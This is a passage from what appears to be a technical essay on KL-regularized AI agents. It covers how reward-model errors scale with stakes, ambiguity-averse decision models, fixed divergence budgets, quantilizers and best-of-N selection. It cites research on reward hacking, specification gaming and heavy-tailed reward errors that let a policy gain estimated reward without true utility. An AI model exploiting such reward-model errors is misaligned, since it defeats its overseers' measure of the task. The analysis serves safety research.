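The previous section considered a mistaken estimate, where drastic action actually does one unit of harm at s = 1 and four at s = 4. The agent therefore overestimates the reward for drastic action by 4 at s = 1 and by 16 at s = 4. The opponent could cut that reward by 4 if it raised the reward for waiting by 0.06, so the error at s = 1 is about the size the agent guards against. The agent's true average reward there is 0.21, slightly better than its penalized score of 0.17. The error at s = 4 is more than twice the largest cut the opponent can make, and the agent's true average reward is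 −3.7, despite a penalized score of 5.13.

### How fast do reward errors grow?

The λ needed to guard against errors in the reward depends on how large those errors might plausibly be at each level of stakes. The opponent's limit contains Δr only in the ratio Δr/λ, so if plausible errors double, λ has to double to keep them within the limit. To guard against overestimating an action's reward by e, λ must be at least e / log(1/π0(a)). For an error of 4 on drastic action, this minimum is 0.58.

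Suppose plausible errors grow in proportion to s^p, where p is some fixed number, and a developer sets λ to match. If λ1 is the right information price at s = 1, the price at stakes s is λ1 s^p, and the effective precision is

s / (λ1 s^p) = s^(1−p) / λ1.

As the stakes rise, the agent moves away from its default if p is below 1 and back towards it if p is above 1. The table shows its behaviour at s = 4 with λ1 = 1.

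| How errors grow | Information price at s = 4 | Effective precision | Wait | Act drastically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (p = 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.5% | 96.3% |
| As the square root of the stakes (p = ½) | 2 | 2 | 44.2% | 19.8% |
| In proportion to the stakes (p = 1) | 4 | 1 | 75.7% | 1.7% |
| As the square of the stakes (p = 2) | 16 | 0.25 | 87.4% | 0.2% |

Errors do not grow with the stakes when the uncertainty is about a fixed amount. Suppose a shop is considering a cheaper supplier. It knows how much it would save on each item but not what a one-off import fee will be. If it orders four times as many items, the saving is four times as large, but the uncertainty about the fee is the same. The shop therefore has good reason to act more boldly on its estimate for the larger order.

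A decision may also matter more because it covers more cases. If a policy applies to 400 people instead of 100, and the errors in their estimated benefits are independent, the errors partly cancel and the total error only doubles, so p = ½. But if the estimates are all wrong for the same reason, such as a flawed trial of a drug that all 400 people will take, the errors don't cancel and the total is four times as large, so p = 1. Multiplying a reward model's output by four also gives p = 1, because it multiplies the errors by four too.

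Errors can grow faster than the stakes when a larger action changes the conditions on which the estimate depends. For example, an investor's estimate might ignore how their own purchases raise the share price. If an order four times as large raises the price four times as much, the investor pays that larger increase on four times as many shares, so the error is sixteen times as large (p = 2). Errors may also grow quickly when other people can gain by misleading the agent, since larger sums give them more reason to try.

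Many decisions mix these types of uncertainty. A fixed uncertainty may dominate at low stakes and a proportional one at high stakes, so p can change with the stakes. Errors on different actions may also grow at different rates, and a single λ can't match them all. Anyone who leaves λ unchanged as rewards grow is in effect assuming that p = 0. That assumption is reasonable for the import fee but hard to defend for a learned reward whose errors come from the same flaw in every case. Checking it requires measuring the errors at more than one level of stakes.

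### Can any policy be given an opponent?

One objection to this reading is that it is available for any policy that gives some probability to every action in the default. Whatever λ we choose, the formula λ log(π/π0) defines an opponent for that policy. Ortega and Lee themselves say that, for any policy, one can construct an objective that the policy optimizes. Brekelmans and colleagues add that the same policy corresponds to different opponents under different penalties. Even under the KL penalty, multiplying the rewards and λ by four leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but the amount its opponent subtracts from the reward for drastic action grows from 2.83 to 11.3. So nobody could tell from the agent's choices alone which opponent it was guarding against.

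Eysenbach and Levine (2019) face a similar difficulty. They prove that, for a class of problems in which an agent does not know which task it has to complete, there is a reward for which an entropy-regularized agent behaves optimally. They acknowledge the "obvious criticism" that the proof does not show how to find that reward.

Indifference does not hold for every policy. If the agent in the example simply followed its default, the opponent would leave the rewards at 0, 1 and 3. The agent could then gain by acting drastically more often, so following the default would be suboptimal. Brekelmans and colleagues show that indifference also fails for another suboptimal policy. Someone who already knows the rewards, the default and λ can therefore use indifference to test whether a policy fits the exponential formula. But an agent that merely saves effort would also pass, so the test can't show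 why the agent stays close to its default.

The limit that Brekelmans and colleagues derive for KL divergence depends only on π0 and λ, so a developer can write down in advance which reward errors the opponent can choose. The sets of errors in Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 proof and in Derman and colleagues' derivation of the KL penalty depend on the agent's policy, so they change with the agent's choices. With the fixed limit, a developer can measure the errors that the reward model actually makes and check whether they are among those the agent is protected against.

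The limit may not fit the errors in a learned reward. It allows for larger overestimates of actions that are rarer under the default. That seems plausible, since the people who trained the reward model probably had fewer examples of rare behaviour to judge. But a reward model can also badly overrate something the agent does all the time. At λ = 1, the KL penalty protects the agent in the example against overestimates of the reward for waiting only up to 0.11. If such errors are the main worry, the method of Derman and colleagues would lead to a different penalty.

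## What happens when the doubt is about the state of the world

An agent can know what every outcome is worth and still doubt how likely each one is. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent modelled this doubt with an imagined opponent who changes the probabilities, unlike the reward adversary, which changes the rewards. An agent that guards against this opponent becomes more pessimistic as the stakes rise, so it may accept a bet for small amounts and refuse the same bet for large ones. A KL-regularized agent that trusts the odds would instead take the bet more often as the amounts grew.

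### An opponent who pays to change the odds

Let q be the agent's best guess at the probabilities of the possible states of the world, and let u(x) be the utility an option yields in state x. The opponent replaces q with another distribution p and pays θ per nat of divergence between them. The agent values the option at

V = min over p of [ Σ p(x) u(x) + θ D(p‖q) ].

Agents who choose this way have "multiplier preferences". Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets θ as the agent's trust in q. When θ is infinite, the penalty for changing q is infinite, so the opponent leaves it alone and the agent maximizes expected utility. When θ is close to zero, the agent values each option by its result in the worst state with positive probability under q.

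By the same algebra that gave the KL-regularized agent's best policy, the opponent's best choice is

p*(x) = q(x) exp(−u(x)/θ) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The option is then worth −θ log Z. If we multiply every utility by the stakes factor s, this becomes

V(s) = −θ log Σ q(x) exp(−s u(x)/θ).

Raising the stakes by multiplying the utilities by four has the same effect on the agent's choices as lowering its trust by dividing θ by four.

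### A bet that stops being worth taking

An agent is offered a bet that, by its best guess, yields +1 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Declining yields 0. The bet's expected utility is 0.4, so an expected-utility maximizer takes it at any stakes. The table shows how an agent with θ = 10 values it.

| Stakes factor s | Expected utility under q | Chance of losing under p* | Value to the agent |
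|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 17% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 27% | −0.09 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 55% | −2.94 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 98% | −27.2 |

The agent accepts the bet at s = 1 and refuses it at s = 2. The switch comes at about s = 1.85.

At s = 1, the bet is worth −0.01 on average under the opponent's odds, but the opponent incurs a penalty of 0.22 for imposing them, which brings the total to 0.21. The agent accepts because the penalty is larger than the expected loss under those odds. Each percentage point that the opponent adds to the chance of losing lowers the agent's average payoff by 0.06 at s = 1 and by 0.24 at s = 4. The penalty for a given change in the odds is the same at both stakes, so the opponent shifts the odds further when the stakes are higher.

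Dividing the value by s shows that the agent can switch only once, and only from accepting to refusing:

V(s)/s = min over p of [ Σ p(x) u(x) + (θ/s) D(p‖q) ].

For each p, the expression in brackets falls or stays the same as s rises, and so does the minimum. If the bet has negative value at some level of stakes, its value is also negative at every higher level. The same argument applies when the alternative is a sure gain that grows in proportion to s.

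At low stakes, the value is approximately s·E[u] − s²·Var(u)/(2θ), with the mean and variance taken under q. The expected gain grows in proportion to the stakes, while the deduction for doubt grows with their square. For this bet, the approximation is 0.4s − 0.162s², so at s = 0.1 doubt removes only about 4% of the expected gain.

If the chance of losing were one in a million instead of one in ten, the agent would still refuse the bet above s = 27.5. Making the loss 100,000 times less likely raises the threshold only about fifteenfold. Similarly, giving drastic actions a low default probability did little to stop the KL-regularized agent from taking them.

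As s grows without limit, V(s)/s approaches the utility of the worst state that q allows, which is −5 here. In that limit, the agent ignores every other feature of the bet.

### Why the sign is reversed

The best score a KL-regularized agent can reach is

λ log Σ π0(a) exp(s r(a)/λ).

Replacing λ with −θ, and actions with states, gives the multiplier formula. In both problems, whoever chooses a distribution incurs a penalty for its divergence from a reference, and the choice moves further from that reference as s rises. The KL-regularized agent chooses the distribution over its own actions, so higher stakes give it more reason to accept a larger penalty in order to make better actions more likely. With multiplier preferences, an opponent chooses the distribution over states and incurs the penalty, so higher stakes give the opponent more reason to make worse states more likely.

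Anyone who argues that the KL-regularized agent is ambiguity-averse has to specify what the ambiguity is about. Under the reward-adversary reading, the agent loses caution as the stakes grow, just as it does under the original objective. If the doubt is instead about the odds and θ stays fixed, the agent becomes more pessimistic as the stakes grow. Both models use KL divergence, so its presence doesn't show which one applies.

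### What the axioms commit the agent to

Strzalecki identifies the conditions a person's choices must satisfy for this model to describe them. He starts from the axioms for variational preferences, a broader class that Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced. In that class, the opponent can face any penalty c(p) that satisfies some mild conditions, such as θ D(p‖q). He adds Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle: if two options give the same result in some states, the choice between them should not depend on what that result is. If at least three separate events matter to the agent, these axioms hold exactly when the agent has multiplier preferences.

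The sure-thing principle, together with the other axioms, implies that the agent ranks options by the average under q of some function φ of utility. Another axiom, weak certainty independence, implies that adding the same amount to every utility leaves the ranking unchanged. For both to hold, φ(x + k) must equal a(k)φ(x) + b(k), where a and b depend only on k. The only increasing functions of this kind that fit the remaining axioms are the straight line and −exp(−x/θ), up to a change of units. The straight line gives expected utility, and the exponential gives multiplier preferences, even though KL divergence appears in none of the axioms.

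Any ambiguity-averse agent that obeys all the axioms must have a single finite θ, so it must become more pessimistic as utilities are scaled up. To stay equally ambiguity-averse at every scale, it would have to break one of the axioms.

Strzalecki also shows that θ, like the information price, has to be converted when only the units of utility change.

Oddly, the agent would refuse the bet at s = 4 but accept a one-in-four chance of playing it. Suppose a draw from a box whose contents everyone knows will cancel the result with probability ¾. In every state, this offer has a quarter of the fourfold bet's utility, the same as the original bet, so the agent values it at 0.21 and accepts. If the agent could decide after the draw, it would refuse whenever the draw let it play.

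### Telling doubt from dislike of risk

Because the agent ranks options by an average of −exp(−u/θ), nobody could distinguish it from a risk-averse expected-utility maximizer by its bets on unknown odds alone, as Strzalecki notes. The difference shows only when the agent also faces known odds, which it treats as an ordinary expected-utility maximizer would.

In Ellsberg's two-box example, suppose the prize has a utility of 2 and the agent considers either colour equally likely in the box with the unknown mix. With θ = 10, the agent values the known box at 1.00 and the unknown box at 0.95. If the prize is ten times as large, these values become 10 and 5.7. The unknown box is never worth more than 10 log 2, or about 6.9, however large the prize, because the opponent can make losing certain by incurring a penalty of that size.

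Strzalecki describes how an experimenter could use these boxes to measure θ. The experimenter first finds the sure amount of money that a person considers as good as the known box, which gives the curvature of their utility function. The equivalent amount for the unknown box then gives θ. Repeating the measurement with a larger prize would test the prediction about stakes, because a single θ should fit both prizes. If the estimate of θ rises with the prize, the person's pessimism grows more slowly than the model predicts.

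### A limit on the opponent instead of a price

In maxmin expected utility, a model due to Gilboa and Schmeidler, the opponent can choose any distribution from a fixed set. Suppose the agent thinks the chance of losing the bet could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. The lowest expected utility comes from 0.15 and equals 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10. At stakes s it is 0.10·s, which is always positive, so the agent takes the bet at any stakes. Its distrust lowers the expected gain by the same share, 75%, whatever the stakes.

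The set can also be defined with KL divergence. Hansen and Sargent's "constraint preferences", which Strzalecki classes as a kind of maxmin, allow every distribution within a fixed divergence η of q. A limit of 0.012 nats lets the opponent raise the chance of losing to 0.15. Strzalecki reports that economists mostly use a penalty on divergence instead, because it is easier to work with mathematically. If the stakes are fixed, the choice doesn't matter, because some penalty produces the same distortion as the limit. At s = 1, that penalty is about θ = 13, but keeping the chance of losing at 0.15 when s = 4 would require θ = 52. A modeller who chooses a fixed penalty for convenience is therefore also assuming that the distortion grows with the stakes.

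Which version is better depends on where the doubt comes from. Suppose the agent has watched 100 rounds of the bet and seen ten losses. If the true chance of losing were 55%, it would almost never see so few. Raising the payments does not change this record, so it makes little sense for the agent to act as if losing were 17% likely at one level of stakes and 55% likely at another. This favours a fixed set of distributions.

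A fixed θ is more plausible when a real person can influence the odds. A swindler who can rig the bet at some expense has more reason to do so when more money is involved, so the agent should be warier of larger bets. A fixed θ also suits an agent that wants protection against rare disasters and does not intend p* to represent its beliefs. But at high stakes this agent will refuse very good bets, such as the one with a one-in-a-million chance of losing, and it has to accept that.

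### Adding to utility and multiplying it

Theorists classify models of ambiguity aversion by how the agent's aversion responds to two changes in utility. Under constant absolute ambiguity aversion, the agent stays equally averse to ambiguity when the same amount is added to every utility. Under constant relative ambiguity aversion, it stays equally averse when every utility is multiplied by the same factor. Only the second change matters for the stakes factor. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) classifies the main models as follows.

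| Model | Every utility rises by the same amount | Every utility is multiplied by s > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, including a KL budget | Same aversion | Same aversion |
| Variational, including multiplier | Same aversion | Same or greater aversion |
| Confidence preferences | Same or less aversion | Same aversion |

The row for variational preferences follows from the argument about V(s)/s, with c(p)/s in place of (θ/s) D(p‖q). Higher stakes make the opponent's penalties smaller relative to the payoffs, so aversion increases except in special cases such as maxmin, where every penalty is zero or infinite.

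In Chateauneuf and Faro's model of confidence preferences, the agent divides the expected utility under each distribution by its confidence in that distribution and takes the lowest result. Because the model divides where variational preferences add a penalty, multiplying the utilities by a factor multiplies the result by the same factor.

Even under constant relative ambiguity aversion, raising the stakes of a bet can change an agent's choice if its fallback stays fixed, because this model measures utility upwards from the worst consequence the agent could ever face. One rule in the family values an option by the geometric mean of its utilities across states, weighted by q. Suppose an agent who follows this rule is 20 units above the worst consequence when it declines the bet. At s = 1, it values the bet at 20.3, so it accepts. At s = 4, losing would leave it at zero, which makes the geometric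 mean zero, so it refuses. Its choice would stay the same only if the 20 units grew along with the stakes. Maxmin avoids this problem because it also satisfies the condition in the other column.

An agent in the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji can respond in any of these ways. The agent assigns weights to several candidate probability models. It computes the option's expected utility under each one, applies a function φ to each result and takes the weighted average. A concave φ makes the agent dislike differences in expected utility across the models. Fabbri and colleagues show that, for an ambiguity-averse agent in this model, higher stakes reduce the aversion exactly when φ has decreasing relative risk aversion, the standard measure of how a curve's bend changes with scale.

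Suppose an agent of this kind thinks the chance of losing is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, so the bet's expected utility is either 0.7s or 0.1s. If φ is a square root, the bet is worth 0.33s at any stakes. If φ is exponential with θ = 10, the bet is worth 0.40 per unit of stakes at s = 1 and 0.36 at s = 10. This agent becomes more pessimistic as the stakes rise, as the multiplier agent does, but the value never falls below 0.10 per unit. It still takes the bet, because the expected utility is positive even under the worse of its candidate models. The multiplier agent has no such lower bound, since its opponent can choose any odds if it accepts the penalty.

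Fabbri and colleagues also construct models in which ambiguity becomes more tolerable as utilities are scaled up. If such an agent prefers an ambiguous option to a sure one at low stakes, it will still do so when both grow in proportion. They argue that these agents may bet against each other in financial markets even when they share the same beliefs. Ambiguity aversion alone therefore does not determine how an agent responds to stakes. Most models do make a definite prediction about absolute changes. Baillon and Placido (2019), in *Testing constant absolute and relative ambiguity aversion*, observe that most imply constant aversion as people become better off overall, but their experiment did not support this.

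### When the stakes are in money

The classification above concerns changes in utility rather than money. Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2019) study changes in wealth in *Ambiguity Aversion and Wealth Effects*. They find that multiplying every final amount of money changes ambiguity aversion in a consistent direction only if the agent's attitude to known risks stays the same, which requires utility to be a logarithm or a power of wealth.

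Whether larger stakes make an agent with multiplier preferences more or less ambiguity-averse depends on the curvature of its utility. Multiplying all final amounts by four makes the agent more ambiguity-averse if utility is the square root of wealth, and makes no difference if it is the logarithm. If utility is −1 divided by wealth, every utility shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the agent becomes less ambiguity-averse. An experiment with money could produce any of these patterns without contradicting the model, unless it also measured the curvature of utility.

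An agent can become bolder as it gets richer even if it becomes more cautious as the bet gets larger. Suppose it has constant absolute risk aversion, with utility −exp(−c/100) for c dollars. Adding $100 to every outcome multiplies every utility by 0.37, which is equivalent to lowering the stakes. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that an agent of this kind with multiplier preferences becomes less ambiguity-averse as it gets richer. If it divides its wealth between a safe asset and an ambiguous one, holding some of each, it puts at least as many dollars in the ambiguous asset when it is richer.

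### An agent with both penalties

A single agent can both stay near a default policy and distrust its model of the world. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, combine the two. Their agent pays for departures from its default, while an imagined opponent pays to distort its beliefs about how the world works. In a single decision, the agent first works out the pessimistic value V_a(s) of each action a by the multiplier formula. It then chooses with probabilities

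π(a) = π0(a) exp(V_a(s)/λ) / Z.

In their notation, α is 1/λ and β is −1/θ. A positive β describes an optimist, whose beliefs are distorted towards favourable possibilities.

The distortion applies only to the agent's uncertainty about the world, not to probabilities it knows. To apply this to the bet, suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it lives in a world where the bet pays and a 10% chance that it lives in one where the bet loses. Its default is to take the bet with probability 0.1, and λ is 1. The table compares its behaviour at θ = 10 with that of an otherwise identical agent that trusts its beliefs.

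| Stakes factor s | Chance of betting with distrust | Chance of betting without distrust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 35.5% |

At low stakes, both agents become more likely to bet as the stakes rise, and it would take many observations to tell them apart. The distrustful agent's chance of betting peaks just below s = 1 and then falls. At about s = 1.85, the bet is worth nothing to this agent, so it bets with its default probability of 10%.

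As s grows, this agent moves away from its default, returns to it, and then moves away in the opposite direction. A KL-regularized agent cannot do this when a single factor multiplies all its rewards. Here the utilities grow in proportion to s, but the pessimistic values the agent uses to choose do not. The bet's pessimistic value falls from 0.21 at s = 1 to −2.94 at s = 4.

Whether the agent bets more or less often than its default depends only on the sign of the bet's pessimistic value, and therefore on s/θ. The information price λ determines how far the agent moves from its default. A strong default toward betting slows the agent's retreat from the bet as stakes rise, but does not prevent it. If the agent's default were to bet 90% of the time, it would bet 92% of the time at s = 1 and still 32% at s = 4.

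### Pessimism without staying near the default

The three-action example shows the difference between the two senses of caution more clearly. Suppose the drastic action is the earlier even gamble between 8 and −2, and the agent doesn't trust the even odds. With θ = 10 and λ = 1, it values the gamble at −1.25 at s = 4, instead of at its mean of 12. Its chance of acting drastically falls from 0.5% at s = 1 to about one in 22,000 at s = 4. If it trusted the odds, that chance would rise from 1.7% to 96.3%.

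The distrustful agent also moves further from its default as the stakes rise, even as it avoids the gamble more strictly. At s = 4 it takes routine action 86% of the time, compared with 10% by default, and its divergence from the default has risen from 0.08 to 1.59 nats.

As the stakes grow without limit, both penalties become negligible, and the agent always takes the action with the best worst case. In this example that is routine action, so the agent becomes the extreme pessimist described at the start. However, it still rules out any action with a default probability of zero and any state to which its best guess gives a probability of zero.

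The exception for states matters a great deal when the agent's rewards are wrong, because doubt about the state does not protect the agent from an error it makes in every state. If it believes that drastic action earns 3 in every state, the opponent has no bad state to make more likely. The agent then acts drastically 96.3% of the time at s = 4, however little it trusts its probabilities for the states.

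A designer can partly avoid this by including a state in which the reward estimate is wrong. Suppose the agent gives a 10% probability to a world where drastic action does one unit of harm, and 90% to one where it earns a reward of 3. With θ = 10, its chance of acting drastically is 1% at s = 1, 48% at s = 4 and 4% at s = 10. If it fully trusted the 10% figure, the chance would be 84% at s = 4 and almost 100% at s = 10. The agent that distrusts the figure eventually becomes safer as the stakes rise, but only after a range in which it is more dangerous than it was at the start. This approach also works only if someone has thought of the relevant mistake.

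### Simulations in a grid world

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their combined agent in a simulated grid, where it had to get from a start to a goal. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into a hole and −0.01 for each ordinary step. Some squares, which they called chance tiles, pushed the agent to a neighbouring square with probabilities it didn't know. The default policy gave every available move the same probability. Routes along the bottom of the grid crossed chance tiles, and routes along the top avoided them. Each side had a wide corridor and a shorter, narrow one beside the holes.

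| Information price λ | Attitude to unknown squares | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | Optimistic | Wide corridor with chance tiles |
| 1/3 | Pessimistic | Wide corridor without chance tiles |
| 1/11 | Pessimistic | Narrow corridor without chance tiles |
| 1/11 | Optimistic | Narrow corridor with chance tiles |

The pessimism parameter kept the agent away from squares it was uncertain about. The other parameter set the penalty for departing from a random default. When this penalty was high, the agent often moved at random, so it took a longer route to avoid the narrow corridors, where it was likely to stumble into a hole.

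The researchers varied λ and θ but kept the rewards fixed, so they did not test higher stakes directly. In their model, multiplying all rewards by s has the same effect on behaviour as dividing both λ and θ by s. The pessimistic agents had θ = 0.0025, which is so small beside rewards of 1 that they already planned for something close to the worst case. Lowering θ further would probably change little. A 3.7-fold rise in stakes would therefore have roughly the same effect as moving from the pessimist with λ = 1/3 to the one with λ = 1/11. The agent would move more precisely and take the shorter route, but would still avoid the unknown squares.

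In another experiment, the agent updated its beliefs each time it entered a chance tile. A higher information penalty made the agent move more randomly, so it explored more but eventually performed worse. Optimism also encouraged exploration, though less as the agent learned how the tiles worked. Early on, a very optimistic agent could persist with a bad route.

The learning experiment included only optimists, so it does not show how a pessimist learns. The formula suggests that a pessimist's caution would also fade once it had enough data, since the opponent has nothing left to distort when the agent knows the odds. But the agent gets data about chance tiles only by entering them, which a pessimist tries not to do. Raising the stakes gives it more reason to stay away, so it is less likely to discover that a tile is safe.

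## Rules that keep the same caution at every scale

A KL-regularized agent moves further from its default as the stakes rise because the penalty per nat of divergence stays fixed while the rewards grow. A developer can avoid this and still measure distance by KL divergence, either by fixing how far the agent may move and letting the penalty adjust, or by letting the agent use only the order of the rewards and not their size. Under either rule the agent behaves the same way at every s, though the same behaviour can do more harm when more is at stake.

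### A budget instead of a price

As *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) notes, KL regularization can be a penalty with a constant weight or a constraint with a fixed bound. Under the constraint, the agent chooses π to maximize

s · E[r], subject to D(π‖π0) ≤ K,

where K is its budget in nats. The budget does not depend on s, so the same policy comes out best at every level of stakes.

The best policy within a fixed KL budget still has the exponential form, with the precision k set so that the agent's divergence from its default equals the budget. Since k = s/λ, the implied penalty weight λ is s/k, which rises in proportion to the stakes s. In the three-action example, the agent diverged from its default by 0.104 nats at s = 1 and λ = 1. If its budget is fixed at 0.104 nats, k stays at 1 as the stakes grow.

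| Stakes factor s | Acts drastically, fixed price λ = 1 | Implied price under the budget | Acts drastically, fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 19.8% | 2 | 1.7% |
| 4 | 96.3% | 4 | 1.7% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 10 | 1.7% |

Someone who saw the agent only at s = 1 could not tell which rule it followed.

The budget also limits the agent when its reward estimates are badly wrong. A budget of 0.104 nats keeps the probability of drastic action at or below 3.8%, however much the agent overrates it. The protection is weaker for rarer actions. If the default probability of drastic action were one in a million, the same budget could raise it to 1.2%, a 12,000-fold increase. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities, so an enormous ratio adds little to the divergence if the agent seldom takes the action. A large budget gives very little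 protection, since 6.9 nats would let the agent in the example take drastic action every time.

Enforcing a budget requires measuring the divergence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that outsiders may lack the access to compute it for a hosted language model, and that estimates over whole sequences of text can take a lot of compute or be noisy. Choosing K is no easier than choosing λ. *MONA* (2025), a paper on preventing reward hacking, points out that the right strength of regularization is hard to judge when the overseer cannot detect the hacking.

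### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and an expected-utility maximizer if the default is a distribution of human actions.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, formally defines quantilization. The agent ranks actions by estimated reward and works down from the top until their default probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these actions at random, in proportion to their default probabilities. If the last action takes the total above q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. Every action above the cut-off is therefore chosen with probability π0(a)/q. At q = 1 the agent follows its default, and as q approaches zero it always takes the highest-ranked action that the default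 ever takes.

In the example, drastic and routine action together have a default probability of exactly 0.1. With q = 0.1, the agent acts drastically 1% of the time, acts routinely 99% of the time and never waits. Multiplying the rewards by s doesn't change their order, so these percentages are the same at every s. They would also stay the same if the estimate for drastic action alone rose from 3 to 3 million. An agent with a KL budget would take drastic action more often after that change, up to a maximum of 3.8% of the time.

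This quantilizer is 2.3 nats from its default, over twenty times as far as the agent with the 0.104-nat budget, yet it takes drastic action less often. It limits how much more likely each action can become, whereas the KL budget limits an average over actions.

That limit gives a guarantee about harm. Suppose each action a has a hidden cost c(a), zero or more, that the reward estimate leaves out. Write Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability of choosing a. Since Q(a) is never more than π0(a)/q,

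Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the default's, which is ten times for q = 0.1 and a hundred times for q = 0.01. This bound holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful.

Taylor also showed that no rule does better by this standard. If a policy makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as the default does, the hidden cost might all fall on that action and exceed the limit. Among policies that keep every action within that 1/q cap, the quantilizer has the highest estimated reward, because it gives the top-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

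The proof holds only if hidden effects are harmful or neutral. Carey shows that the guarantee weakens as the possible hidden benefits grow, and disappears if they have no upper bound. Suppose waiting has a hidden benefit of b and drastic action has a hidden harm of 900b. Under the default, these cancel on average. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 never waits, so it loses the benefit and causes an average harm of 9b, which grows without limit as b grows. If hidden benefits are unlimited and hidden losses are not, either imitation or plain maximization gives a better guarantee than quantilization.

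Carey tested quantilizers trained on human demonstrations in three simulated tasks with flawed rewards: a car between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. In all three, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents trained to maximize the flawed reward. Compared with plain imitation, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. The guarantee applied only in pinball, and the trained agents only approximated the quantilizers in the theorem, so these results are weak evidence for or against the guarantee.

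Best-of-N sampling, a common way to use language models, is close to quantilization. The developer draws N responses from the default model and keeps the one with the highest reward. This also depends only on how the responses rank, and no response can become more than N times as likely as before, so the same proof limits the expected harm to N times the default's. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a version that first discards responses that fail a learned safety filter. As N grows, the final choice can become almost certain to be an unsafe response that the filter wrongly passed, even under conditions where such errors become vanishingly rare. The paper derives limits that do not grow with N for methods that control how far selection moves from what the default covers well, but these methods cannot correct the filter's mistakes.

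MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of default and behave poorly in repeated games. Repetition is a problem partly because the cost limit applies to each choice separately, so the increases in risk can multiply. If a disaster requires a particular series of four choices, quantilizing each choice separately with q = 0.1 can make the disaster 10,000 times as likely as under the default. Quantilizing once over whole four-step plans would make it at most ten times as likely.

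### When the same behaviour does more harm

Suppose the harm from each action grows in proportion to the stakes, and let c0 be the default's expected harm at s = 1. At stakes s, the default's expected harm is s·c0 and the quantilizer's is at most s·c0/q. An agent that acts drastically 1% of the time at every s does ten times as much expected harm at s = 10 as at s = 1. Expected harm also grows tenfold for an agent with a fixed KL budget, and for one that maximizes expected utility over a fixed set of distributions if scaling leaves its choice unchanged.

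To keep expected harm below some limit B, the agent has to become more cautious as the stakes rise. The quantilizer's guarantee stays within B if

q ≥ s · c0 / B.

Since q cannot exceed 1, this is possible only while s is at most B/c0. Beyond that point, the default's own expected harm exceeds the limit, so staying closer to it doesn't help.

If drastic action in the example does one unit of harm at s = 1, then c0 is 0.001. The table uses a limit of B = 0.02.

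| Stakes factor s | Expected harm with q fixed at 0.1 | Smallest q that keeps harm within 0.02 | Acts drastically at that q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 40 | 0.40 | none | – |

The agent gives up all the extra gain from larger rewards to hold the harm steady. Between s = 2 and s = 20, every reward grows tenfold, but the agent's expected reward by its own estimates stays at about 2.04.

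If harm grows faster than the stakes, the limit is lower. With harm proportional to s², the agent in the table would reach it at about s = 4.5 instead of 20. Above the limit, a developer has to change the default, for example by ruling out drastic action, or keep the agent away from the decision.

The rule also requires an estimate of c0, which is hard to get when harm is rare. A developer who watched the default make 1,000 decisions would have a 37% chance of seeing no drastic action.

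The same reasoning applies to a KL penalty. At s = 1 and λ = 1, the agent's expected harm is 0.017. To keep expected harm at that level when s = 4, the developer has to raise λ to about 8. Raising λ to 4 would keep the agent's behaviour constant, but not its expected harm. Above s = 17, no λ is high enough to keep expected harm at 0.017.

### Reward errors with heavy tails

A budget can fail even at constant stakes if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the estimated reward as true utility plus an error, and examines how fast the chance of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance falls more slowly than any exponential.

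Their first theorem assumes only that the reward under the default is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean. It shows that, for any target reward and any positive KL budget, some policy within the budget has an average reward above the target. One way to build such a policy is to raise the total probability of responses with rewards above some level t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence falls towards zero as t grows, because the agent produces these responses so rarely.

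Suppose the default has a 1/t³ chance of an error above t, and the agent raises that chance to 10/t. At t = 1,000, the chance rises from one in a billion to 1%, the average reward rises by about 15, and the KL divergence from the default is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003 nats. If the default's chance were exp(−t) instead, the KL divergence would be about 10 nats in both cases.

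Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models, assuming that the reward depends only on the finished text. If true utility is light-tailed, a policy that barely differs from the default can have an arbitrarily high estimated reward and no more true utility than the default. Keeping the budget constant as the stakes rise doesn't solve this, because every positive budget allows such policies.

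The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think capping the divergence would probably leave true utility near the default's level, but they base this on an informal model.

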